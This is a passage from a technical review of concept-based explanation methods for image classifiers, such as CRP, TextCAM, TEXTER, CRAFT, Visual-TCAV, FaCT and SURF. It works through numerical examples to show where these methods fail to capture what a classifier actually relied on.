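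In one example, the heat map covered a go-kart and its driver, but the caption mentioned only a "car". In another, CLIP labeled one of two identical objects a kite and the other a bird. ChatGPT did not reliably detect mistakes either. One prompt described the "tiger cat" map as highlighting a cat, but the caption in the same prompt identified the object as a dog. ChatGPT still concluded that the network could probably tell cats from dogs.

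Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models*, darken the unimportant pixels instead of cropping. For a pixel with an attribution v between 0 and 1, the brightness is multiplied by

M = 1 / (1 + exp(α · (β − v)))

Here β is the attribution at which a pixel keeps half its brightness, and α controls how sharp the transition is. With the paper's settings of α = 25 and β = 0.4, a pixel with an attribution of 0.5 keeps 92% of its brightness and one with 0.3 keeps 8%. A vision-language model, which accepts pictures and text, then receives the darkened picture and the predicted label. It describes what is visible, explains how this relates to the label and scores the match from 0 to 5.

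The usual alternative to darkening the photograph is to lay a coloured heat map over it, but the colours can hide details that the model has to describe. Nguyen and colleagues compared the two methods on 200 images and judged whether each text was acceptable. With GPT-4o-mini, they accepted 85.58% of the texts for darkened pictures and 75.62% for heat maps. With Gemini-1.5-flash, they accepted 79.41% and 54.22%, respectively.

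These rates show that darkening helps the second model describe the selected area, but not that the area was the right one or that the classifier responded to what the second model recognised there. The cut-off matters too. When Nguyen and colleagues tried other settings with Gemini, the correlation between its scores and their own rose from 0.50 with β = 0.4 to 0.64 with β = 0.6.

The method also uses the scores to diagnose the classifier. If a prediction is correct but the visible area doesn't match the label, it reports a "misunderstood object". In the worked model, Grad-CAM would leave only the lawn visible, so the vision-language model would find no dog. The method would then report that the classifier had misunderstood the object, even though the dog's head supplies six of the eight points.

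### Ranking channels by relevance

Filtering by region can't separate two concepts in the same place. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with three portraits whose maps all highlight the eyes. A network that estimates age had used large, round irises for a young child, the visible white of the eye for an adult and wrinkles for an older person. The paper's method, concept relevance propagation (CRP), therefore selects channels instead of regions.

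CRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation and has four steps:

1. Pass the score back to a chosen layer and add up the relevance of each channel over all locations.
2. Rank the channels by their totals and keep the highest.
3. For each one, set the relevance of the layer's other channels to zero and continue back to the pixels. This produces a separate map that shows where the channel's evidence lies.
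4. Find other images in which the same channel was highly relevant to a prediction, and show the relevant parts of them as examples.

Step 4 uses relevance rather than activation because a channel can be strongly active in an image without affecting the result. Relevance depends on the class being explained, so the same channel may have different examples for different classes.

The method can separate the evidence in a photograph of a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker. An ordinary map highlighted mainly the bird's head, especially its black eye and a red stripe. CRP found channels for a red spot and for black eyes in that region, but the most relevant feature was the dotted texture of the body. Another channel responded to elongated dots and stripes on the wings. Achtibat and colleagues chose these names after looking at the example images and describe the names as subjective.

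#### Names from a language model

In *LLEXICORP*, Kůr, Bajger and colleagues (2025) automate this last step. They take the five most relevant channels from CRP and send the example images for each to GPT-4o, which names the pattern they share. In a second prompt, they ask how the pattern relates to the highlighted part of the original photograph and to the prediction. In a third, they ask for a summary that combines the answers, without showing the pictures again.

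For a photograph that the VGG16 network classified as an American chameleon with 86.11% confidence, the summary listed these concepts:

| Name | Share of relevance | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Lizards | 40.62% | Body, tail and limbs |
| Elongated shapes with distinct edges | 21.35% | Body, head and tail |
| Elongated green leaves or stems | 21.29% | Surrounding plants |
| Rough, scaly texture | 8.60% | Skin of the body and neck |
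| Circular holes or openings | 8.14% | Eye |

Selecting by relevance has the advantage of including background cues. A method that described only the animal would have missed the leaves, which ranked almost level with the second concept. The five percentages add up to 100%, so they are shares of the selected channels' relevance, not of the whole prediction. If those channels held half of the layer's relevance, "lizards" would account for about 20% of the layer's total.

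A channel's name can describe the examples well but fit the photograph poorly. For a picture of a cheeseburger, GPT-4o named the third channel "wooden cylindrical objects arranged in parallel or patterns", but the channel's map highlighted the French fries. Given the second prompt, the model explained the mismatch by saying that fries have a similar shape and often accompany cheeseburgers. This may be correct, but the instructions allow so many kinds of relation that the model can nearly always find one.

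Twenty-one volunteers rated the explanations of eight images. They agreed that the explanation was useful for understanding the prediction in 92% of answers for the most relevant concept, and in 56% to 58% for each of the other four. These ratings measure plausibility, but they suggest that a long list of concepts adds little for most readers.

### Turning channel weights into words

Class activation mapping assigns every channel a weight for the chosen class. *TextCAM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses these weights both to combine the channels' activations into a heat map and to combine the channels' meanings into words.

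To find the meaning of channel k, they select the training images that activate it most and those that activate it least. They convert both groups to CLIP vectors and calculate the direction p(k) that best separates them. If a(k) is the channel's average activation over the image and w(k) is its weight for the class, then

text vector = sum over k of w(k) · a(k) · p(k)

The method then looks for a few words whose CLIP vectors add up to approximately the text vector, penalizing choices of words with similar meanings. It can also divide the channels among the chosen words and draw a map for each. For an American egret, the maps for "gangly", "feathered" and "long-necked" highlighted different parts of the bird.

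Zhao and colleagues tested this with computer-generated pictures of red and blue cubes and balls. Two classifiers used the same image features, but one classified shape and the other colour. Their Grad-CAM maps for a blue cube were almost identical, since both highlighted the cube. TextCAM produced "cube" for the first classifier and "blue" for the second. It gave the right kind of word for all 100 test images with each classifier, even when the scene contained yellow cylinders as a distraction.

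In this case, words clearly add information that a heat map lacks. The case is also easy, because the method selected from only six words and the pictures varied in few ways. Grad-CAM's weights were less stable on some transformers, and unreliable weights affect both the words and the map.

### Selecting features in a transformer

TEXTER, the method that Yamauchi and colleagues introduced in 2026, tries to correct the "cushions" explanation by selecting features before it looks for words:

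1. It applies integrated gradients to the network's internal features, with a baseline of all zeros, and keeps the six units with the highest attributions.
2. It generates an artificial picture, called a concept image, that activates these six units as strongly as possible.
3. It runs the concept image through the network and converts the resulting vector to CLIP's format, using the same linear conversion as Text-To-Concept.
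4. It compares this vector with about 130 candidate descriptions and returns the closest ones. A language model proposes 100 candidates from the class name, and a vision-language model proposes 30 after looking at the photograph.

For the cat photograph, this produced "whisker spots". Unlike Text-To-Concept, TEXTER can also explain a class that the network did not choose. One network mislabelled a photograph of a water snake as "stick insect". TEXTER's explanations for "stick insect" included "slender antennae", which suggests that the network mistook twigs in the background for parts of an insect. Its explanations for "water snake", the class the network did not choose, included "slithering through vegetation".

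The six units work well only if each one represents a specific concept, which units in transformers often don't. Suppose a layer has two units, and fur changes their activations by (1, 1) while grass changes them by (1, −1). The first unit responds equally to both. A picture that activates it as strongly as possible could show fur, grass or a mixture, so selecting this unit doesn't identify a single concept to explain.

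A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites such activations as a list in which most entries are zero. In the example, an ideal one would have an entry for fur and another for grass, so it would turn (1, 1) into (1, 0) and (1, −1) into (0, 1). TEXTER's version computes the list from the classifier's feature vector f and then reconstructs the vector from it:

list = TopK(W₁ · (f − b))

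reconstruction = W₂ · list

TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts W₁, W₂ and b to make the reconstruction as close as possible to f. Because only a few entries can be active at once, each tends to specialise in one recurring pattern. TEXTER can then apply integrated gradients to these entries instead and keep the top six.

Yamauchi and colleagues generated concept images for 1,000 ImageNet photographs and checked how often the network gave them the same label as the original.

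| Network | Without sparse autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 92% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 83% |
| ResNet-50 trained without labels (DINO) | 79% | 48% |
| Vision transformer | 11% | 99% |
| Vision transformer trained without labels (DINO) | 8% | 89% |

The device is essential for the transformers but harmful for the convolutional networks. The convolutional networks' drop from 79% to 48% is substantial, although Yamauchi and colleagues call their results largely comparable. The drop probably occurs because the list discards some information that those networks need.

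A matching label shows that the selected features are enough to produce the class, but the concept image may still not show the evidence the model used in the photograph. A picture of a typical cat would also be labelled "cat", even if the original prediction was based on something unusual. Because the concept image is artificial, it also doesn't show where in the photograph the evidence lies.

*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to transformers. It uses gradients to trace a feature of the class token, the vector that the classifier uses, back to the patch features that support it. It then changes the patches along one feature's direction and reconstructs the picture, so that a person can see which visual property changed. The paper adds this step because a change in the predicted category doesn't by itself identify the property behind it.

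### Naming concepts first

Some recent methods reverse the order by starting with a set of concepts, then locating each one in the image and measuring its contribution. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) uses a language model to generate a vocabulary for each class, such as "pointy ears" and "whiskers" for a cat, and CLIP to find the matching regions. *CE-FAM* (2025) trains an extra branch of the network to imitate a vision-language model, uses that branch's gradients to locate concepts, and measures how each concept affects the class score. *ConEx* (2026) discovers concepts automatically and gives each one a vector, a location and a contribution, but it does not cover locating concepts in vision transformers.

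A method that starts with a saliency map can't recover a concept once the map has excluded its region. A method that starts with concept names can still show the user a concept that scores low, but it can't report one missing from its vocabulary. For example, a language model asked about pneumonia would probably propose signs of disease in the lungs but not the hospital's metal tag in the corner of the X-ray, which a saliency map could highlight.

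### The filter applied to the worked model

The choice of attribution method can completely change the words in the final explanation, even if the naming step makes no mistakes. This can happen in the worked model, for example, if the filter keeps only the regions tied for the highest attribution.

| Attribution method | Ears | Muzzle | Grass | Concepts explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient or Grad-CAM | 0 | 0 | 2 | Grass |
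| Occlusion, one region at a time | 0 | 0 | 2 | Grass |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | 2 | Ears, muzzle |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, cap built as a difference of two ReLUs | 3 | 3 | 2 | Ears, muzzle |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, cap built as a constant minus one ReLU | 0 | 0 | 8 | Grass |

Every row has the same photograph, score and region names. A reader of the first explanation would conclude that the classifier mistook a lawn for a dog, while a reader of the third would conclude that it recognised the animal and ignored the background. TextCAM with Grad-CAM weights would lead to the first conclusion, and TEXTER, which uses integrated gradients, would lead to the second. CRP could lead to either, depending on how the network computes the cap.

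The explanation also depends on the rule for which regions to keep. If the filter keeps every region with at least half of the highest attribution, integrated gradients gives "ears, muzzle, grass". Gradients and occlusion still give only "grass", because any threshold above zero excludes regions with zero attribution. Keeping a fixed number of concepts, such as LLEXICORP's five, would make the filter include irrelevant regions such as the clouds and the fence. If it kept only two and rescaled their shares to total 100%, as in the lizard example, the ears and muzzle would get 50% each under integrated gradients, and the explanation would not show that a quarter of the score came from the grass.

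## Whether the chosen concepts are the ones the model used

An explanation from a region filter makes a stronger claim than the saliency map behind it. If it lists "ears, muzzle", most readers will conclude that the model recognised the dog by its ears and muzzle. This conclusion rests on three assumptions:

1. The regions with high attributions hold the evidence the model used.
2. Dropping the regions with low attributions loses no evidence.
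3. The concept that a person or language model names in a region is the property the model responded to.

All three have to hold for the same prediction. If each held for 80% of predictions, independently of the others, all three would hold for about 51%. A better saliency map can improve the choice of regions but not the names.

### Evidence that has a substitute

When either of two regions would be enough for the prediction, like the ears and muzzle in the worked model, it is hard to say which regions hold the evidence. A filter based on occlusion drops both, while one based on integrated gradients keeps both but doesn't show that either can replace the other.

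Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) report a similar case in *Hide and Seek*. They studied PRUE, a network that marks crop fields using two satellite images of the same land, one from the planting season and one from the harvest. They hid types of land cover in one image or both. For land with complex cultivation patterns, hiding it in only one image had almost no effect, while hiding it in both had a large effect. They conclude that the network has learned that such land looks different in the two seasons. But the measurements also fit a simpler explanation, that either image alone provides enough evidence. A filter that hid one region at a time would have dropped this concept, although the network used it.

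### Evidence without a region

Some evidence is spread across the whole image, such as a sepia tint or the faint traces an image generator can leave. If 100 regions each contribute 0.08 points to a score of 8, a filter that keeps the ten highest-ranked regions retains only 0.8 points. The naming step then describes whatever objects happen to be in those regions.

When a prediction depends on a concept being absent, the image has no pixels of that concept to highlight. In *Visual-TCAV*, De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) trained networks on photographs of cucumbers, taxis and zebras. Each class had its own lettered tag, and the share of training images with tags ranged from 0% to 100% across the networks. The network trained with tags on every image labelled anything without a cucumber or taxi tag "zebra", whether or not the zebra tag was present. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients highlighted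 the entire image. A language model asked to describe the highlighted area would probably mention stripes and grass.

A simple formula shows the difficulty. Let C and T be 1 if the cucumber or taxi tag is present and 0 otherwise:

zebra score = 5 · (1 − max(C, T))

A photograph with neither tag scores 5, and hiding any part of it doesn't change the score. A blank baseline also scores 5, so the integrated gradients attributions sum to zero. We can see what the score depends on only by adding a tag.

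### Colour and shape in the same pixels

A golf ball's round shape and its dimples occupy the same pixels, so a region filter either keeps both or drops both. De Santis and colleagues use this example to show why a location doesn't identify a concept. They also describe an ox that a network labelled "dalmatian", where the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the score. A filter could correctly select the animal's body, but a person might then name its horns or hide and miss the spots.

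Saliency maps that cover a whole object make it harder to tell which concepts the model used. *MACE* (Kumar, Sehgal and colleagues, 2020) reports that saliency maps tended to highlight almost the entire object and looked nearly the same for different classes. If the map covers all of a wolf, filtering concepts by the map removes the background but leaves every property of the animal as a candidate. *MACE* splits the network's feature maps into smaller concepts and estimates the relevance of each one. For one photograph of a wolf, only the legs supported the runner-up class, "fox".

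Separating two such properties requires an edit that changes one and preserves the other. *Hide and Seek* includes an edit that replaces each hue with its opposite but keeps the brightness, edges and texture. Applying it to the ears could distinguish a network that detects brown fur from one that detects pointed outlines. But black, white and grey have no hue to change, so this edit could not show whether a network relies on a panda's colouring.

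### Wrongly dropped and wrongly kept concepts

When a region's importance is in doubt, it is safer to keep it, although this leaves more concepts to name and test. A user can rule out clouds that a filter wrongly kept by hiding them and seeing that the score stays at 8. But if the filter wrongly drops the ears, they are never named, and testing the remaining concepts cannot recover them.

A user can sometimes notice that the filter has dropped something. If it keeps only the grass, the grass alone scores 2 and the rest of the photograph scores 6, so most of the evidence must be outside the grass. But this check doesn't identify the missing concept, and it fails completely for absent concepts, as in the zebra formula, where the kept and dropped parts both score 5.

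The later test can also wrongly reject concepts the model used. If either the ears or the muzzle is enough for the prediction, a user who hides one concept at a time would reject both. Testing pairs avoids this, and ten candidate concepts require only 45 pair tests on top of the 10 single ones. But pair tests would still miss three concepts if any one of them is enough.

### Hiding a named concept

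Hide and Seek, the method that Tokas and colleagues propose, starts with the name of a concept and measures what happens when the concept disappears:

1. SigLIP, a model trained to match images with text, converts the name into a vector and compares it with every patch of the image.
2. The method selects patches whose similarity is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, typically about 7% of them.
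3. It tries seven ways of filling these patches: blur, black, white, an average colour, noise, blurred noise and the opposite hue. It keeps the one that moves SigLIP's vector for the image most directly away from the concept.
4. It runs the original and altered images through the model being explained.

The attribution is the difference between the two probabilities:

attribution = P(class, original image) − P(class, altered image)

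The method needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on captioning models and on models with secret weights. In nine of ten captioning models, "tie" was among the 20 concepts that most shifted the wording towards male terms.

Tokas and colleagues compared the concept rankings from Hide and Seek and TCAV with a reference ranking for networks that classify faces. They made the reference by blacking out areas that people had marked and recording the change in probability. With a ResNet-18 network, the rank correlation was 0.615 for Hide and Seek and 0.319 for TCAV. On photographs of everyday scenes, where software marked the areas, the correlations were 0.315 and 0.030. But the reference was made by hiding concepts and measuring the effect, so it favours a method that does the same, as Tokas and colleagues acknowledge.

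They therefore ran another test, in which they added a coloured block for each class to a share of the training images, ranging from 0% to 100%. The attributions of ordinary concepts should shrink as the networks come to rely on the block, and they did. The correlation was 0.85 for faces and 0.82 for scenes, while TCAV showed no significant relationship. This test avoids the circular comparison, but it uses only the average size of the attributions, so a method that attributed predictions to the wrong concepts could also pass if those attributions shrank. The list of concepts also didn't include the block, so the attributions could not show what the networks were using instead.

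Hide and Seek still depends on SigLIP to find the right patches. When Tokas and colleagues used CLIP for this step and left the preprocessing unchanged, the correlation for faces fell from 0.615 to 0.237. Hiding a patch removes everything in it, so masking a smile may remove lipstick too. The method might also black out one concept and blur another in the same photograph, in which case part of the difference between their attributions would come from the choice of filling. Even when SigLIP no longer detects a concept, the filling may leave traces of it that the classifier can use.

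Tokas and colleagues warn that the method can't handle concepts without a location, such as lighting, and that it may confuse concepts with similar vectors. Because it hides one concept at a time, it can also miss interchangeable evidence. Tests of PRUE would have missed such evidence if they had never masked both images together.

### Finding concepts inside the model

Other methods look for concepts in the network's activations and only then locate them in the image. An early saliency map can therefore not exclude a concept. CRAFT, the method behind the example of the astronaut labelled "shovel", takes random crops from images that the network assigned to one class and records their activations at a chosen layer. It then approximates the table of activations A by the product of two smaller tables with no negative numbers:

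A ≈ U · Wᵀ

Each column of W is a concept, and each row of U gives the strength of every concept in one crop. For "chain saw", the concepts included the engine and the blade, but also a human head, jeans, vegetation and a tree trunk.

To measure importance, Fel and colleagues multiply each concept's strength by a random number between 0 and 1 and record how much the score varies. The total Sobol index of a concept is

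index = average variance when only this concept varies / total variance

The numerator is calculated with the other concepts held fixed, then averaged over all their possible strengths. If the worked model had one concept per region, the indices would be 0.51 for the ears, 0.51 for the muzzle and 0.14 for the grass. The head ranks first despite the saturation, because the calculation includes cases in which the ears are weak and the muzzle matters. The indices add up to more than 1 because the interaction between the ears and the muzzle is counted in both of their indices. The indices measure only the size of an effect, so a concept that counts against "dog" could rank as highly as one that supports it.

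In the prediction test by Colin and colleagues that used huskies and wolves, people who had seen CRAFT's explanations correctly predicted 95.5% of the network's answers by the last round, compared with 84% for Grad-CAM. For the two species of fox, however, people who had seen CRAFT's explanations did worse than people who had seen none.

People also can't always tell what a concept is. In another experiment, 37 participants without expertise in the field looked at five crops, one from a different concept, and found the odd one out in 61% of cases. CRAFT can split a hard-to-understand concept into smaller ones at an earlier layer, which raised the figure to 67%. The network's actual concepts may therefore still have no clear name, and Fel and colleagues warn that interpreting the crops leaves room for confirmation bias.

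CRAFT also assumes that the two tables capture what the network uses and that setting a concept's strength to zero removes it cleanly. The factorisation may not be unique, although repeated runs gave similar results. CRAFT shows where a concept appears using a saliency method such as Grad-CAM, so a poor map can misplace a correctly identified concept.

#### Concepts chosen by the user

Visual-TCAV lets the user define a concept with example images, about 30 if they come from a web search. It subtracts the average activations of random images from those of the examples, which gives every channel a weight for the concept. These weights combine the channels into a map of where the network detects the concept, regardless of the class. The method then applies integrated gradients to the channels, with all activations at zero as the baseline, and adds up the results:

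attribution = sum over locations of [concept map · sum over channels of (concept weight · channel's attribution)]

Suppose a location has an attribution of 0.4 for a colour channel and 0.1 for a texture channel, and the concept map is 1 there. "White", with weights of 1 and 0 on these channels, gets 0.4, while "dimpled", with weights of 0 and 1, gets 0.1. Selecting regions could not produce this difference, because both concepts are at the same location.

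De Santis and colleagues tested this on 200 wrongly tagged photographs of each class. Networks trained with more tags were less accurate on these photographs, which showed that they relied more on the tags and less on the objects. The attributions for "cucumber" and the taxi tag closely followed this change. TCAV scores, which don't measure the size of an effect, stayed high for both objects and tags.

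Visual-TCAV can assess only the concepts that the user supplies, and it can't show whether the list is complete. Attributions also overlap. In the golf ball example, a concept with weights of 1 and 1 would get an attribution of 0.5, which includes the attribution already given to "white" and "dimpled". The method keeps only positive attributions, so it can't show evidence against a class. In the zebra experiment, it correctly gave the zebra tag almost no attribution, but the network's answers were what showed that the missing tags mattered. De Santis and colleagues apply the method only to convolutional networks, because self-attention mixes information between a transformer's patches.

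*ConEx* discovers concepts automatically, so it needs no example images. It isolates parts of an image with segmentation masks and adapts the masking to the type of network, which keeps the masks' edges and fillings from contaminating the concepts. It also introduces two scores that measure how well the learned vectors match their concepts and classes. A person still has to recognise the concepts, and patterns that cover the whole image may not fit into a segment.

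### Building concepts into the model

A model can also be made to calculate its scores from concepts, which removes the need to estimate their contributions afterwards. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, place a sparse autoencoder inside an image classifier, so that everything after it depends only on the autoencoder's list of concepts. The rest of the network consists of B-cos layers, in which a unit with weights w of length 1 outputs

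(w · x) · |cos(w, x)|^(B − 1)

The cosine measures how well the input x matches the weights, and B controls how strongly a poor match reduces the output. The network adds no constants, so for any given image it reduces to a weighted sum. The concepts' contributions add up exactly to the class score, and the pixels' contributions add up exactly to each concept's activation. In one example, "yellow" supplied 4.3% of the score for "school bus".

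Adding the autoencoder to B-cos networks lowered their ImageNet accuracy by less than 3%. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues removed concepts in order of contribution, the scores fell faster than when they used rankings from other methods. They also found a few concepts that contributed to every decision. Removing these sharply reduced accuracy, but listing them would not explain why the network classified one image as a bus and another as a dog.

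FaCT can explain mistakes that a single heat map leaves unclear. One of its networks labelled a basketball photograph "volleyball". Concepts resembling a ball, jerseys, a person in a shirt and limbs contributed to both the "basketball" and "volleyball" scores, while another concept supported only "volleyball". An automatic naming method called the first two concepts "balls" and "jerseys", but it called the person in a shirt "rugby" and the limbs "flexible", and these were the best of three suggestions for each. A concept's contribution can therefore be exact even when its name is misleading.

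Pixel maps can make concepts easier to name. Thirty-eight volunteers rated how interpretable concepts were on a five-point scale. For a concept that responded to the background, the average rating rose by 3 points when people saw the pixels responsible for it as well as the example images. The ratings show that people found a meaning, but they don't show whether it was correct.

An exact sum also doesn't predict what happens if a concept is removed, because the weights in the sum depend on the image. If the ears and muzzle contributed 3 points each, removing the ears could raise the muzzle's contribution to 6 and leave the total unchanged. FaCT explains only networks built this way, so it can't show which concepts an existing conventional classifier uses.

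### Rules with absent concepts

*Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) presents FLUENT, a method that explains images with expert-written rules that can include missing features. For example, a green metallic sweat bee has a green head and thorax and pollen on its hind legs, but no fuzzy body or dense hind-leg hair. Separate predictors estimate whether each concept is present. To illustrate a present concept, FLUENT blacks out one patch at a time and highlights the patch whose loss most reduces that concept's predicted score. For an absent concept, FLUENT finds a similar image that contains the concept and highlights it there.

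FLUENT chooses a rule by combining the classifier's label with the predicted concepts and the known error rates of both. Suppose the classifier chooses between two classes and is right 80% of the time, each concept predictor is right 90% of the time, and each concept occurs in half the images. The predictors output "green" and "not fuzzy", but the classifier chooses the class whose rule requires "green and fuzzy".

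| Rule | Label factor | "Green" factor | "Fuzzy" factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green and fuzzy | 0.8 | 0.9 · 0.5 | 0.1 · 0.5 | 0.018 |
| Green and not fuzzy | 0.2 | 0.9 · 0.5 | 0.9 · 0.5 | 0.041 |

FLUENT selects the second rule with a confidence of 69%, even though that rule belongs to the class the classifier rejected. The rule may describe the bee well, but it can't be the reason for the classifier's answer. Mirhaji and colleagues state that their rules do not reconstruct the classifier's internal process.

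The rules and the classifiers also differed in accuracy. On artificial images, one ResNet-50 classifier was right 39.0% of the time, while the rules pointed to the correct class in 85.3% of cases. On bee photographs, the rules were less accurate than the classifier for all twelve networks tested. One classifier was right on 99.7% of the photographs and its rules on 85.8%, with an average confidence of 0.967. The expected concepts for each bee came from its species group, so nobody had checked that they were visible in every photograph.

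A researcher could test whether a classifier uses the absence of fuzzy hair by adding fuzzy hair to the image and checking whether the score falls. The wrongly tagged photographs in the zebra experiment are a test of this kind. Such a test again depends on the quality of the edit.

### Measuring the fidelity of concept explanations

Methods that discover concepts automatically are usually tested by removing the concepts they rank highest. Some tests grey out or repaint pixels, CRAFT sets a concept's strength to zero, and CDISCO also sets network weights to zero. Kumar and Ahuja reject all of these tests in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*. The replacement problem affects concepts as well as pixels, because removing one concept may leave traces of it or change others.

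They propose a test called SURF, which leaves the image alone and asks how well the explanation reproduces the network's output. For each class, it multiplies every concept's strength by its stated importance and adds up the results:

rebuilt score = sum over concepts of importance · strength

SURF compares the rebuilt scores with the real ones for all classes. It also converts both into probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences. If the network gives "dog" 90% and "cat" 10%, and the explanation gives them 60% and 40%, the error is (0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.3. The error ranges from 0, a perfect match, to 1.

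Kumar and Ahuja checked the test with explanations whose quality they knew. An explanation made from the network's own final weights had an error of 0. Replacing the importances with random numbers raised the error to 0.862, and making the concepts random too raised it to 0.883. An older test gave a perfect result even with random importances, because it never used the importances.

They then applied SURF to seven methods on a ResNet-50 network that recognises 101 kinds of object, with five concepts per class.

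| Method | How it finds concepts | Error in probabilities | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | Main directions of variation in the activations | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ConceptSHAP | Directions that preserve accuracy | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | Factorisation without negative numbers | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ICE | Factorisation without negative numbers | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| MCD | Groups of directions | 0.426 | 99.4% |
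| HU-MCD | Groups of directions, with image segmentation | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | Sparse list of features | **0.195** | 99.2% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. One reason is that most learn concepts separately for each class. The concepts for "dog" come only from pictures of dogs, so they give unreliable results when used to calculate a dog score for a picture of a chair. With more concepts, four methods barely improved or got worse, while MCD and HU-MCD improved and then levelled off.

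CRAFT's error is close to that of a random explanation, but this may overstate its faults. Sobol indices are shares of variance, not weights, so adding them up can give scores on the wrong scale. Softmax then turns small differences in score into nearly equal probabilities, even when the right class comes first, as it did for CRAFT in 90.6% of cases. The result does show that adding up CRAFT's numbers doesn't recover the network's output, but CRAFT may still have found the right concepts for the predicted class.

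SURF applies only to the final layer, where the network computes a weighted sum. Earlier layers can contain interactions that no such sum reproduces. In the worked model, attributions of 3, 3 and 2 add up to the correct score of 8 for the full photograph. When the ears are hidden, the remaining attributions add up to 5, but the model's score is still 8. A comparison across many photographs would reveal this error only if some showed dogs with covered ears or muzzles.
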